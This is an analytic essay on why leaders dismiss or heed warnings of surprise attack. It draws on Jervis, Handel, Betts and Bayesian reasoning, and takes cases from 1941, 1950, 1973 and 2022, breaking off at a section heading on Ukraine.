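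Rashad's point is strong. Egypt's plan depended on catching Israel's reservists at home, so an Egyptian agent had good reason to keep quiet until the attack began. Marwan instead gave Israel about ten hours' warning and an accurate outline of the plan. The attack time he gave, 18:00, was wrong, but this looks like an honest mistake because it was the time in the plans he knew. His April warning was probably honest too, if Sadat did stand down at Assad's request. Marwan may still have served both sides at different times, or Egypt may have known more about him than he realised.

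Even if Zeira was right about Marwan, it would not help his defence much. He played down the danger in October because he still believed what Marwan had reported years earlier, not because he distrusted him. Whoever Marwan was working for, AMAN also had the tanks on the Golan, the bridges at the canal and the departing Soviet families to interpret. Zeira defended himself for decades and did not admit that he had been wrong until 2025, in an interview on his deathbed at the age of 97.

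## When a reasonable leader would doubt a true warning

Stalin, Zeira and the American commanders in Hawaii were very different people, but all of them failed to anticipate an attack. Gat argues in an INSS article that closed minds and odd personalities can't be the main explanation, because surprise attacks succeeded regardless of who the victims were. Even if his count oversimplifies the cases, it is worth asking whether a sensible person who had read the same reports, without knowing what came next, would have believed them.

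Robert Jervis, Michael Handel and Richard Betts gave the best-known explanations of why leaders dismiss accurate warnings, mostly in the late 1970s. They argued that much of what looks like stupidity in hindsight comes from problems that even careful people cannot eliminate.

### Fitting evidence to expectations

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested people with playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had partly confirmed a guess, almost nothing could change it.

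Jervis thought this habit could be rational. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a person who revised the theory for every awkward fact would never learn anything. He wrote that "too little rigidity can be as bad as too much." In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He knew stars did not move that way, so he crossed out one observation, put a question mark next to the other and missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis warns against condemning him too quickly, because most observations that contradict a good theory turn out to be mistakes.

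Judging another government's intentions is hard because that government may be lying and because the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. Jervis compares this to looking at a ball with one eye, when it could be a golf ball nearby or a basketball further away. An army massed on a border is ambiguous in the same way.

Being right doesn't prove that someone reasoned well. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler in the 1930s and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis argues that both men interpreted each German action to fit what they already believed. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives a similar example of a general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the usual way to tell which is to check many such forecasts together. Few leaders face enough possible invasions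 for anyone to do that.

Jervis still thought that people are more often too closed to new information than too open to it. So his theory explains why a reasonable leader would resist a surprising report, but also predicts that most leaders will resist for too long.

### Handel's paradoxes

In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) found no direct link between how much information a government has and whether it avoids surprise. He summed up his pessimism in five paradoxes, two of which came from the 1973 war.

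A warning can look false because it worked and the attacker cancelled the attack. Betts takes this paradox, which recurs in the literature, from the historian Avi Shlaim. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that even people inside the government may not notice the success, because usually nobody can prove that the forecast prevented a disaster.

This makes it hard for a leader to learn whom to trust. Suppose an adviser has warned of war four times. Twice the army went on alert and the enemy backed down, and the other two times there was no threat. The leader remembers four alarms and no attacks. Checking many forecasts together, as Friedman suggests, would not help much, because the leader's response changed the results.

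Handel also described what later writers call the risk paradox: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems". The victim dismisses a reckless plan and does not prepare for it, which makes the plan less risky. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, explains how this works when a weak side attacks a strong one. The weak side is drawn to surprise because it can do things to an unprepared enemy that it could never do in an ordinary battle. The strong side imagines the same plan against its own alert forces and decides that nobody would be foolish enough to try it.

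The analyst therefore has to persuade a commander that the enemy is about to do something that looks like a mistake, and sometimes is one. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts dismissed reports that the communists planned to start a popular revolt in South Vietnam. They were right that the population would not revolt, but the offensive came anyway. In September 1962, an American intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba because it was too risky. Nikita Khrushchev went ahead even though Soviet advisers had told him much the same thing.

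The risk paradox fits Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973, since both attacked stronger countries. It does not explain every surprise. Gat's list includes the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and in both cases the attacker was much stronger.

### Why Betts distrusted the remedies

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts concluded that reorganising the intelligence services will not solve the problem if it lies mainly with leaders who reject correct estimates. The usual proposals were to assume the worst, appoint a devil's advocate to challenge the prevailing view, merge agencies, reward or punish analysts, or train people to reason better. Betts thought each would either be impractical, because leaders have too little time, or create new problems while solving old ones.

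A Senate committee criticised American officials for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. Betts notes that the problem was mostly the reverse in the 1973 war, when people ignored the raw signs because analysts had concluded in their finished work that war was unlikely. A rule to trust finished analysis over raw reports would therefore have helped in the Cyprus crisis but done harm in the 1973 war.

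Having several advisers argue in front of the leader is also less helpful than it sounds. Debate can strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert will struggle to decide between experts who disagree. Assuming the worst has a more obvious drawback, since a government that treats every military exercise as an invasion will spend most of its time mobilising unnecessarily.

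Betts also lists American equivalents of the reforms Shlaim discussed for Israel, such as a separate intelligence adviser to the head of government. Yet American intelligence also failed to predict the 1973 war, which is good evidence that no arrangement of offices guarantees a warning. A reform that prevents one disaster in three may still be worth having, even if it causes some false alarms. And even if some failures are inevitable, that doesn't excuse any particular one.

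### How much a report should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, makes the problem more precise. It combines the leader's prior probability with the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the report is if an attack is coming than if it is not. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

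The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack this month, which is odds of 2 to 98. A spy then reports that an attack is coming. The spy would send such a report 90 per cent of the time if an attack were coming and 9 per cent of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 20 to 98, a probability of about 17 per cent. Even though the spy is good, a leader who reasons correctly should still think the attack probably won't come.

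Now suppose someone may have planted the report. A foreign government that wants to drag the leader into a war would send a warning whether or not it was true. If such warnings mean the leader would hear one 30 per cent of the time when no attack was coming, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability of an attack to about 6 per cent.

| What the leader has heard | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability |
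|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| One good report | 10 | 20 to 98 | 17% |
| One report that may be planted | 3 | 6 to 98 | 6% |
| Two independent reports that may be planted | 3 × 3 = 9 | 18 to 98 | 16% |
| Two such reports with one hidden origin | 3 | 6 to 98 | 6% |

The last two rows would look the same to the leader. Two spies in different cities may each have heard the news from a separate German officer, or both may have heard it from people repeating one rumour in Berlin. In the second case the later report adds nothing. When an agency hides its sources to protect them, it is harder for the leader to tell whether they overlap.

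David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell account for this problem in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. In their model, an analyst treats sources that depend on each other as a single source. When a new report changes the analyst's opinion of a source, the analyst must reconsider everything that source said earlier.

In the risk paradox, a plan's apparent recklessness lowers the leader's prior probability of attack. If that prior is 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the same good report, with a likelihood ratio of 10, raises the probability only to about 2 per cent.

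Bayes' rule also shows what is wrong with Zeira's story of the parrots. Each parrot repeats the same forecast whatever is happening at the border, so both have a likelihood ratio of 1. A leader learns nothing from either, even though the blue one is nearly always right. Counting by days also makes war look more remote than it is. If war comes about once in 3,000 days, the chance of war is about 0.03 per cent tomorrow but about 11 per cent over the next year. A government deciding how many tanks to keep at the front this year should care about the yearly figure.

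### False alarms

A false alarm should lower the leader's trust in its source. If the leader expected a spy to give false warnings 9 per cent of the time, but the rate turns out to be 30 per cent, the ratio for the spy's next warning falls from 10 to 3. Wirtz describes a different effect, the "cry-wolf syndrome", in which repeated false warnings make people less sensitive to any later alarm. The spy's false warnings are a good reason to trust the spy less, but a much weaker reason to ignore a border guard who has never raised an alarm before.

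The leader also has to ask why the attack did not come. If the enemy never planned one, the source was wrong. But if the enemy planned an attack and postponed it, as Egypt seems to have done in the spring of 1973, the source was right and the enemy has shown that it is willing to fight, so the leader should be more worried after the quiet month. The victim can't easily tell the two cases apart, so even a careful leader can draw the wrong lesson.

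### Acting on a warning one doubts

Whether to act on a warning is a separate question from whether to believe it, because a precaution can be worth taking against an attack that will probably not happen.

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the attack comes, and averts a loss of L if it does. If the probability of attack is p, the precaution saves p × L on average. The leader should therefore act when p × L is greater than C, which means when

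p > C / L

The action threshold is the probability of attack above which mobilising is worth its cost. If mobilising costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50, the threshold is 2 per cent. A leader who has one report that may be planted can reasonably doubt it and put the chance of attack at 6 per cent. The leader should still mobilise, because 6 per cent is three times the threshold.

This rule is hard to follow in practice. A leader who mobilises each time the probability of attack reaches 6 per cent will order about sixteen needless mobilisations for every one that meets a real attack. Those seventeen mobilisations cost about 17 units and save 50, but the public will see sixteen expensive mistakes. Handel recommended a similar rule for vulnerable states such as Israel. He wrote that, when in doubt, it is always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost.

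Handel also saw that repeated mobilisation could make an army less alert. This is one of two common reasons for setting the threshold higher. The other is that the precaution may provoke the enemy. Both are harms that the precaution does when no attack was coming, and they can go into the same formula. If H is the average size of that harm, the leader should act when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × H. Rearranged, this gives

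p > (C + H) / (L + H)

If a needless call-up tires the reserves and slows their next response, and this does 4 units of harm, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. Suppose instead that mobilising has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened, and that the war would do 200 units of harm. H is then 10, and the threshold rises to about 18 per cent, higher than any probability in the table. A leader who feared provoking Germany, as Stalin did, could therefore believe a good spy as much as the evidence allowed and still have a reason to wait.

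Vague timing raises the threshold too. If mobilisation costs 1 unit a week and the warning says only that an attack will come within six months, keeping the reserves out for all 26 weeks costs 26 units, and the threshold rises to 52 per cent. This is why governments can accept a strategic warning and still leave their reservists at home. Handel wanted analysts to agree in advance on signs that would separate real alarms from false ones. These included the behaviour of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilisation in more than one enemy country, both of which Israel saw in October 1973.

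But these arguments apply only to precautions that are expensive, tiring or visible to the enemy. Camouflaging an airfield is none of those things, so H is close to zero and the threshold goes back to C / L. The leader in the example thought there was a 2 per cent chance of attack before any report arrived, so even without a warning, the army should already have taken any harmless precaution that costs less than a fiftieth of the loss it averts.

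### A model of the Pearl Harbor decision

Blum and Paté-Cornell apply this reasoning to the threat of a Japanese carrier attack in 1941. They imagine a navy analyst in Washington who, from 27 November, must decide every twelve hours whether to warn of an attack or wait for more evidence. The carriers may be heading for Oahu, Manila Bay, Singapore and the Kra Isthmus, Borneo, Thailand or the Kuril Islands.

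The analyst first estimates how likely each target is and how urgent the carriers' orders are. The analyst then estimates where the carriers are now and uses that to calculate when they could come within range of each target. Finally, the analyst weighs the drawbacks of an alert against the risk of waiting, allowing for the time the defenders need to respond.

The paper uses American documents of the period to estimate the initial probability of an attack at 55 per cent for Manila Bay and 6 per cent for Oahu. Adding the collapse of diplomacy and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming raises the estimates to 85.5 per cent for Manila Bay and 9.5 per cent for Oahu.

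Blum and Paté-Cornell track the carriers by dividing the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, about a day's sailing at 27 knots. American intelligence placed the carriers in Japanese home waters on 26 November and heard nothing from them after that. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat this silence as evidence of where the carriers were. They assume an 80 per cent chance of hearing nothing if the carriers were at home or in the open ocean, 50 per cent if near one of the targets, and 20 per cent if near China or Japan's central Pacific islands. They also allow for the possibility that the two American listening stations were not working properly, in which case the silence would not help locate the carriers.

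On these assumptions, each silent day made it less likely that the carriers were close to the Philippines. Silence was equally likely whether they were in port or crossing an empty part of the ocean, so it could not help distinguish between the two. In the model, the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week rises slowly and is still only 2.5 per cent on 6 December.

Yet under the model, an alert for Oahu is justified on 2 December, when the probability was still too small to show up on the paper's graph. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an attack on Oahu without warning would do 100,000 times as much damage as an alert. By the simple formula, an alert is then justified at any probability above 0.001 per cent. They also assume that the defenders need two days' notice.

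The authors acknowledge that no document supports these costs, which rest on their own "sense of history", and that the alert on 2 December depends strongly on them. A ratio of 100,000 seems too high if an alert means interrupting the fleet's training and sending it to sea, perhaps several times. For 5 December, they estimate about a half per cent chance of an attack on Oahu within four days, so an alert would be worthwhile if it averted a loss more than roughly 200 times its cost. It is reasonable to believe that of the Pacific Fleet, but with the ratio of 50 from the earlier example, the analyst should have kept waiting.

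The model also leaves out some of the difficulties that mattered most in the real cases. It assumes that a crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never completely false, and that the analyst does not lose credibility. It also assumes that the analyst and the leader want the same things and that nothing stops the alert from reaching the leader. The model cannot show that its starting probabilities are wrong. Blum and Paté-Cornell point out that an analyst who begins by thinking Manila Bay much more likely than Oahu will still think so after ten days of silence. They conclude that analysts should warn about unlikely attacks that would be very damaging, not only about the most likely one. The model supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular date.

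### Waiting for certainty

In 2024 the defence researcher Regan Copple criticised military plans that depend on a clear final warning in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. Copple describes a meeting where American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about how to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan, and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple also reports a growing belief among less senior officials in Washington that such a warning will always come in time for final preparations, and thinks planners should instead use ambiguous warning, based on the enemy's posture and readiness to start a war.

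Copple is right about any army that needs warning before it can defend itself, as the Israeli army did in 1973. An enemy planning a surprise will try to keep the evidence ambiguous, so a leader who waits for certainty will usually still be waiting when the attack comes. *Punched in the Face*, a thesis on Australia's defence strategy, likewise concludes from history that predictions will often be wrong. Handel had already advised armies to plan on having no warning time.

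Copple says less about the downsides of acting on ambiguous warnings. The article's main examples are attacks that did happen, so they don't show how many needless alerts the same policy would have produced in quiet years. Whether a warning justifies action probably depends on the precaution. To use invented numbers again, an army could unlock its ammunition at a 1 per cent chance of attack, cancel leave at 5 per cent and call up its reserves at 20 per cent. Such a plan would let commanders respond to a doubtful warning without first agreeing on whether it was true.

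Gat reaches a similar view in the INSS article. He accepts that Israel cannot keep its reserves mobilised for long, but thinks it is a mistake to treat readiness as all or nothing. In his view, a government should always ask what forces would be in place if the enemy attacked without specific warning.

### What the calculations cannot excuse

A leader may reasonably doubt one report, or several that might share an origin, but ignoring evidence from many separate sources is much harder to justify. With the same 2 per cent starting point, three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the probability to about 36 per cent, and four raise it to about 62 per cent. Stalin could treat all the evidence from the last days before the German invasion as one report only if a single deception explained it all, and each new kind of evidence made such a deception less plausible.

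A leader who suspects deception has to give less weight to reassuring reports as well as alarming ones. No prior can justify Stalin's uneven suspicion, because a prior contains no information about which reports are genuine.

Another mistake is to count the same belief twice. AMAN could reasonably start by thinking an attack was unlikely in 1973. But once it had used that belief to explain away the Egyptian and Syrian build-ups, it could not also count those explanations as new reasons for confidence. Jervis cites research by the psychologist Charles Dailey, who found that people who judged someone early had more trouble absorbing later information. Dailey suspected that an observer who does this "mistakes his own inferences for facts".

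In his 1976 book on misperception, Jervis distinguished the reasonable habit of fitting evidence to beliefs from an irrational kind of consistency. According to The Cove's *Book Review*, people who reason in the irrational way pursue too many objectives at once, without admitting that they have to give up one thing to get another, and may reach none of them. Zeira looks like an example, since he called the listening devices his insurance but left them unused, partly to protect them.

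The argument that leaders were rational to doubt warnings is weakest when they refused precautions that took little effort, such as running Hawaii's radar centre for longer hours or spacing out the aircraft on Soviet airfields. Such precautions are worth taking even when an attack seems unlikely, so even a leader who doubted every report should have taken them.

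## Leaders who refused one warning and believed the next

For decades, most research on surprise attack looked only at attacks that had succeeded. Robert Jervis admitted that this was a flaw, and that he had kept doing it himself while telling others to study intelligence successes too. His admission opens *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), a collection of reviews of *Intelligence Success and Failure*, the 2017 book in which Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott tried to correct the flaw.

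One weakness of Wohlstetter's argument about noise is that there is noise before almost every attack. Suppose a historian studies ten surprised armies and finds that all ten had contradictory reports. If armies that were ready for an attack had reports just as contradictory, the contradictions can't explain why some armies were surprised and others weren't.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott studied three wars that began with a surprise attack, and how the victim in each handled intelligence about the next big move. In two of the wars, the victim did much better the second time. They attribute the difference mainly to the personalities of a few powerful men and to whether those men learned from the first disaster.

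### The wish for a firm answer

One trait they emphasise is the need for cognitive closure, a wish for firm answers that they also saw in Stalin. According to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who developed the idea with Donna Webster, people with a high need "seize" on an early answer that seems good enough, then "freeze" on it and stop taking in evidence against it. The need also depends on the situation. Time pressure raises it, and fear of a serious mistake lowers it.

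In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003) argued that leading Israeli intelligence officers in 1973 had a high need for closure and froze on the view that Egypt would not attack. This fits Zeira's confidence on the eve of the war.

But psychologists normally measure this need with a questionnaire, while historians have to infer it from what Zeira said and did, which is the behaviour they want to explain. In *Sudden Attack*, the Israeli researcher David Siman-Tov makes a similar complaint about a later book by Bar-Joseph on the same three wars, pointing out that the writers Bar-Joseph relies on never analysed these men psychologically.

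### Stalin and the defence of Moscow

By October 1941 the German army was closing in on Moscow, while a large Soviet force remained in the Far East in case Japan attacked. Stalin now accepted intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia. Historians usually give much of the credit for this intelligence to Richard Sorge, the spy in Tokyo whose reports Stalin had distrusted before the German invasion. Stalin moved large numbers of troops west, although this weakened a border he had worried about for years, and he stayed in Moscow himself. The Soviet army held the city and drove the Germans back that winter.

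Bar-Joseph and McDermott conclude that Stalin had learned to restrain his habit of settling on an answer too early. They also think his officers had become less afraid to speak to him.

Erik Dahl, who reviewed the book for the roundtable, agrees that Stalin used intelligence well before the battle but finds its account of his learning unsatisfying. Dahl says the evidence that Stalin learned is largely that he rejected the warnings in June and listened in October. This is circular, because learning is supposed to explain why he listened and so can't be proved by the listening itself.

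Joshua Rovner, another reviewer, doubts that any evidence could prove the theory wrong. The book uses Stalin's paranoia to explain why he distrusted the British warnings. It then suggests that he was not paranoid about Hitler because childhood abuse had led him to identify with aggressors. It attributes his open-mindedness in October to a "fear of invalidity", a reluctance to decide in haste after one terrible mistake. Rovner points out that if Stalin had been wrong again, the book could have blamed his narcissism.

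In Kruglanski's theory, fear of invalidity, or of making a serious mistake, already makes people less hasty, so adding it here isn't arbitrary. But this addition implies that the disaster changed Stalin's behaviour without changing his personality, which makes personality a less important part of the explanation.

Jeffrey Friedman objects more simply that believing an attack will not come differs from believing that one will. He adds that it is presumably easier to prioritize a concrete threat to the capital over a speculative threat elsewhere. Stalin wanted to put off the war in June, when he rejected reports that Germany was about to attack. By October he wanted more troops at Moscow, and the report he accepted, that Japan would not attack, allowed him to move them there. Wishful thinking alone could have produced both decisions. But he took a real risk in October, because Japan could have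 seized Soviet territory if the report was wrong.

### Two surprises in Korea

Of these pairs of warnings, the Korean War's is the one in which nobody seems to have learned from the first. On 25 June 1950 communist North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, the line that divided them. Five days earlier the CIA had reported that the North could invade at any time, and President Harry Truman received a copy. But officials in Washington also had an assurance that the North would not invade. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) explains that they believed only Moscow could order such an attack and that Moscow did not want a world war.

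American troops, fighting under the United Nations flag, nearly lost the peninsula. Then in September General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, and routed it. His forces prepared to cross the 38th parallel and unite Korea.

On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American forces entered North Korea. India passed the warning on. Truman and MacArthur could have acted on it only by stopping short of a complete victory that seemed weeks away. On 12 October the CIA told the White House that it saw "no convincing indication" that China would intervene, according to LAist. Chinese armies began crossing the Yalu River into Korea a day or two later. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman there was little chance of a large intervention and that his air force would destroy any Chinese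 troops who tried it.

From 25 October the Chinese attacked several South Korean regiments and an American one. Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, flew in from Tokyo on the 30th to question 16 Chinese prisoners and declared them "stragglers". Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* adds that Willoughby had assured MacArthur in June that North Korea would not invade. In early November the Americans intercepted a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which army intelligence thought would be enough for 30 divisions. Then the Chinese broke off their attack and disappeared.

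MacArthur resumed his advance in late November. American charts showed 12 Chinese divisions in Korea, but there were 30, with about 300,000 men. The Chinese attack drove the United Nations forces back about 200 miles, and Seoul fell for the second time.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott blame MacArthur's narcissism and Willoughby's habit of telling him what he wanted to hear. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, had argued against blaming one man. MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo and officials in Washington were both wrong, but for different reasons. Washington still thought a Chinese offensive would mean a world war, and the CIA decided that the Chinese had come to protect power stations on the Yalu. MacArthur rejected that theory and wrote that the Chinese "now make first-class soldiers". In early November, his staff warned that China could promptly commit 29 divisions,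 but they thought American bombing would cripple the Chinese army as it had crippled the North Koreans. The North Koreans had depended much more on trucks and artillery than the Chinese did.

Cohen's account is a serious problem for the theory, because MacArthur's personality cannot easily explain why analysts in Washington made the same mistake through separate reasoning. It doesn't excuse Willoughby, who had the prisoners as evidence. Rose blames both headquarters, but another CIA officer, Patton (2002), in *A Personal Perspective*, calls Rose's article an injustice to the analysts of the time.

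The warnings also had weaknesses that a careful reader would have noticed. A message from Panikkar in September had been much milder. The best warnings came from the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, who had an obvious interest in alarming the Americans about the communists. Some of their intelligence seemed to be MacArthur's own information coming back to him, so it confirmed nothing.

Friedman doubts that there was much to learn from the failure in June, since MacArthur was not personally responsible for it and most American analysts were surprised. Dahl objects that poor learning needs explaining as much as the failure it is supposed to explain.

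### The message of 12 October

On 12 October 1973, six days after the surprise attack on Yom Kippur, Golda Meir was meeting her closest advisers. The Egyptians held a strip along the Suez Canal, and the Israelis were considering a ceasefire. During the meeting, Mossad officers bypassed the normal channels to get an urgent message to their chief, Zvi Zamir, who was in the room. Egypt, they reported, was preparing a new offensive.

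Israel's leaders had expected the Egyptians to stay where they were. They acted on the message, which meant dropping the idea of a ceasefire and preparing for a tank battle. The Egyptians advanced towards the Gidi and Mitla passes on the 14th, and the Israelis beat them and then counter-attacked successfully.

Nobody had invited Zamir to Meir's meeting on 3 October, but by the 12th he was taking part in the discussions, and Siman-Tov notes that Zeira had been pushed out of the decision-making circle. Friedman credits Meir's group with listening to officers who disagreed with Zeira and acting on incomplete evidence. So Israel improved partly by reducing the influence of the man who had been wrong. That is sensible after a failure, but it doesn't show that Zeira became more open-minded.

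The message was also more welcome than the warnings of early October. The passes lay well beyond the cover of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, so an Egyptian advance would give Israel a chance to fight on better terms.

### Warnings in wartime

Friedman's other objection is that people find it easier to dismiss a threat in peacetime than during a war. Bayes' rule shows how large this effect could be. In the earlier invented example, one good report raised a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the same leader is already at war with that enemy and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a new offensive, the same report raises the estimate to about 81 per cent, so the leader now believes the warning without having become any better at judging it.

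Leaders also need less convincing to act on a warning once they are at war. By 12 October Israel had called up its reserves and no longer risked provoking a war, because Egypt had already started one. Siman-Tov doubts that an attack during a war should count as a strategic surprise, because the victim's forces are already on alert. Bar-Joseph observes in the roundtable that the victims were unprepared in every case where the attack began a war, but were often ready for attacks during one, and he wants more research into why. His observation suggests that being at war explains much of the improvement that he and McDermott attribute to learning.

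Bar-Joseph's best reply is to extend his comparison of Stalin with Zhukov to other pairs of people who saw similar evidence at the same time, which avoids the problem of comparing peace with war. Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, disagreed with Zeira as Zhukov did with Stalin. The two people in each pair faced about the same amount of noise, so noise can't explain why they disagreed. The comparison shows that individuals matter, but not which trait made the difference, and in any large staff someone is likely to turn out right.

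Rovner suggests that "victory fever" may have contributed. Stalin was proud of his 1939 pact with Hitler, MacArthur had just won at Inchon, and Zeira had been right in May 1973 when others feared war. All three had recent reasons to trust their own judgement. Victory fever would also explain why the disaster of June 1950 did not make MacArthur cautious in November, since Inchon came in between. McDermott calls it probably the most productive idea for further work.

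### Midway and Dahl's two conditions

Dahl argues that governments prevent attacks only when they have both precise tactical warning and receptive leaders, a theory he also applied to Pearl Harbor. He says strategic warning is usually too general to make anyone feel they must act now. Before the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, officials knew the enemy was hostile but had no warning specific enough to make them act. In 1993, by contrast, the authorities stopped a planned attack on New York because they had specific intelligence and the recent bombing of the World Trade Center had made them take the threat seriously.

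His most convincing example is the Battle of Midway in June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor. Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii could read only a small part of the Japanese navy's messages, but what they read pointed to a big operation against a place the Japanese called "AF". Rochefort thought this was Midway, an American island base in the central Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, let him test the idea. The garrison on Midway announced by uncoded radio that its desalination plant had broken down, and soon afterwards the Japanese reported in code that AF was short of water.

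On 27 May Edwin Layton, who had been Kimmel's intelligence officer, gave Nimitz a precise forecast of the Japanese attack on Midway. *The Battle of Midway* (Wirtz, 2025) reports that Layton expected air strikes on the morning of 4 June, from the north-west on a bearing of 325 degrees, and that he predicted the defenders would spot the Japanese at about 7 a.m., 175 miles from the island. Nimitz rushed repairs to a damaged carrier and placed three carriers where they could ambush the attackers. The Japanese attacked on 4 June and lost four carriers.

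Nimitz was trusting some of the same people who had failed to foresee Pearl Harbor. Army officers in Hawaii thought the target was Pearl Harbor again, and the War Department worried about the West Coast. General Marshall feared a trick because one Japanese unit had given Midway as its postal address, which "seemed a little bit too thick". His suspicion was reasonable, because the water test showed that AF meant Midway but could not rule out that the Japanese knew the Americans were listening.

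Wirtz attributes Nimitz's trust to the effort he and his staff made to learn how the analysts reached their conclusions. Nimitz and his staff had also recently seen codebreaking succeed. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020), written in 1944, says that intercepted messages had made it possible to meet the Japanese in the Coral Sea in early May. Nimitz had also limited the harm if Layton was wrong, because the carriers could defend Pearl Harbor from their position as well.

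Dahl's idea of receptive leaders can also become circular if the only sign that a leader was receptive is that he acted. For Midway, there is separate evidence that Nimitz was receptive, because he questioned the analysts and approved a test before the battle. Dahl's other cases of conventional attack are weaker. For the 1973 war, he examines only why the Americans failed to foresee it, not how receptive Israel's leaders were.

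### What changed between refusal and belief

The believed warnings differ from the refused ones in several ways at once.

| Leader and warning | Followed a recent disaster? | Reached the leader directly? | Specific? | Welcome? | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin, June 1941 | No | Yes | More so near the end | No | No |
| Stalin, autumn 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nimitz, May 1942 | Yes | Yes | Very | Partly | Yes |
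| MacArthur, autumn 1950 | Yes, but Inchon came after it | Often through Willoughby | Partly | No | No |
| Meir, morning of 6 October 1973 | No | Yes | Very | No | Yes |
| Meir, 12 October 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, but they rule out some simple explanations. A recent disaster isn't enough to make a leader heed a warning, since MacArthur was caught unprepared in the Philippines even after Pearl Harbor. Direct access to the leader isn't enough either, since Stalin dismissed the warning Fitin gave him in person. Leaders are probably more likely to believe a warning that suits what they already want to do, and *Bringing Politics Back In* likewise argues that leaders' political priorities help determine which warnings they discount. But Meir believed Marwan's final warning even though it was very unwelcome.

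The combination of factors that best fits these cases is close to Dahl's. Meir and Nimitz both believed specific warnings that came directly to them from people they had reason to trust. Stalin is harder to explain this way, because some of the reports he refused in June 1941 were fairly specific. He seems to have believed later intelligence only after a catastrophe, and when the message was more convenient.

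A warning usually becomes specific only when the attack is close. Wirtz points out that Layton's forecast was so exact partly because the Japanese fleet was already moving. Nimitz had about a week to use it, which was enough time to get his ships into position. Meir had about ten hours, but Israel's reservists needed two days.

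## Ukraine in 2022: a warning whose sources could not be shown

American and British officials had about four months' notice of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, far more than Nimitz or Meir had. They warned the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and the main European governments, and kept warning them until the attack. Britain and the Baltic states took the warning seriously, but the leaders of France, Germany and Ukraine mostly did not believe it.

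Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and had backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region ever since. In the spring of 2021 it moved a large force to the border, then sent most of it home. The Intercept (2022) reported that some troops and equipment stayed behind, which would make it easier to mobilise quickly later. When Russia built up its forces again that autumn, it looked like a repeat of the spring, which had ended without an invasion.

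### What the Americans learned

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes the American side, drawing partly on Shaun Walker's reporting for the Guardian. In September 2021, American military analysts noticed that Russia's exercise with Belarus was unusually large and had an unusual mix of forces. In mid-October, President Joe Biden's advisers briefed him using intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. They expected Russia to attack on several fronts in winter, when tanks could cross the frozen ground. Two forces from the north would take Kyiv within days, and Russian military intelligence would remove Zelensky and install a friendly government. Other forces would advance to the Dnieper river and up from Crimea.

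Officials cited in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) said that American spies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. This gave Washington evidence of what the troops were for, which photographs could not show.

The Americans did not yet claim to know that Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, would invade. William Burns, the director of the CIA, visited Moscow in early November and came away thinking that Putin had made up his mind. But in December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still said Putin had not decided. Biden did not say publicly that he was convinced until 18 February (Michigan Public, 2022). In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said Russia was ready to attack but had not yet decided to. His statement was close to what American officials had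 been saying a few weeks earlier, though people now remember him as having got it wrong.

### What they shared and what they kept back

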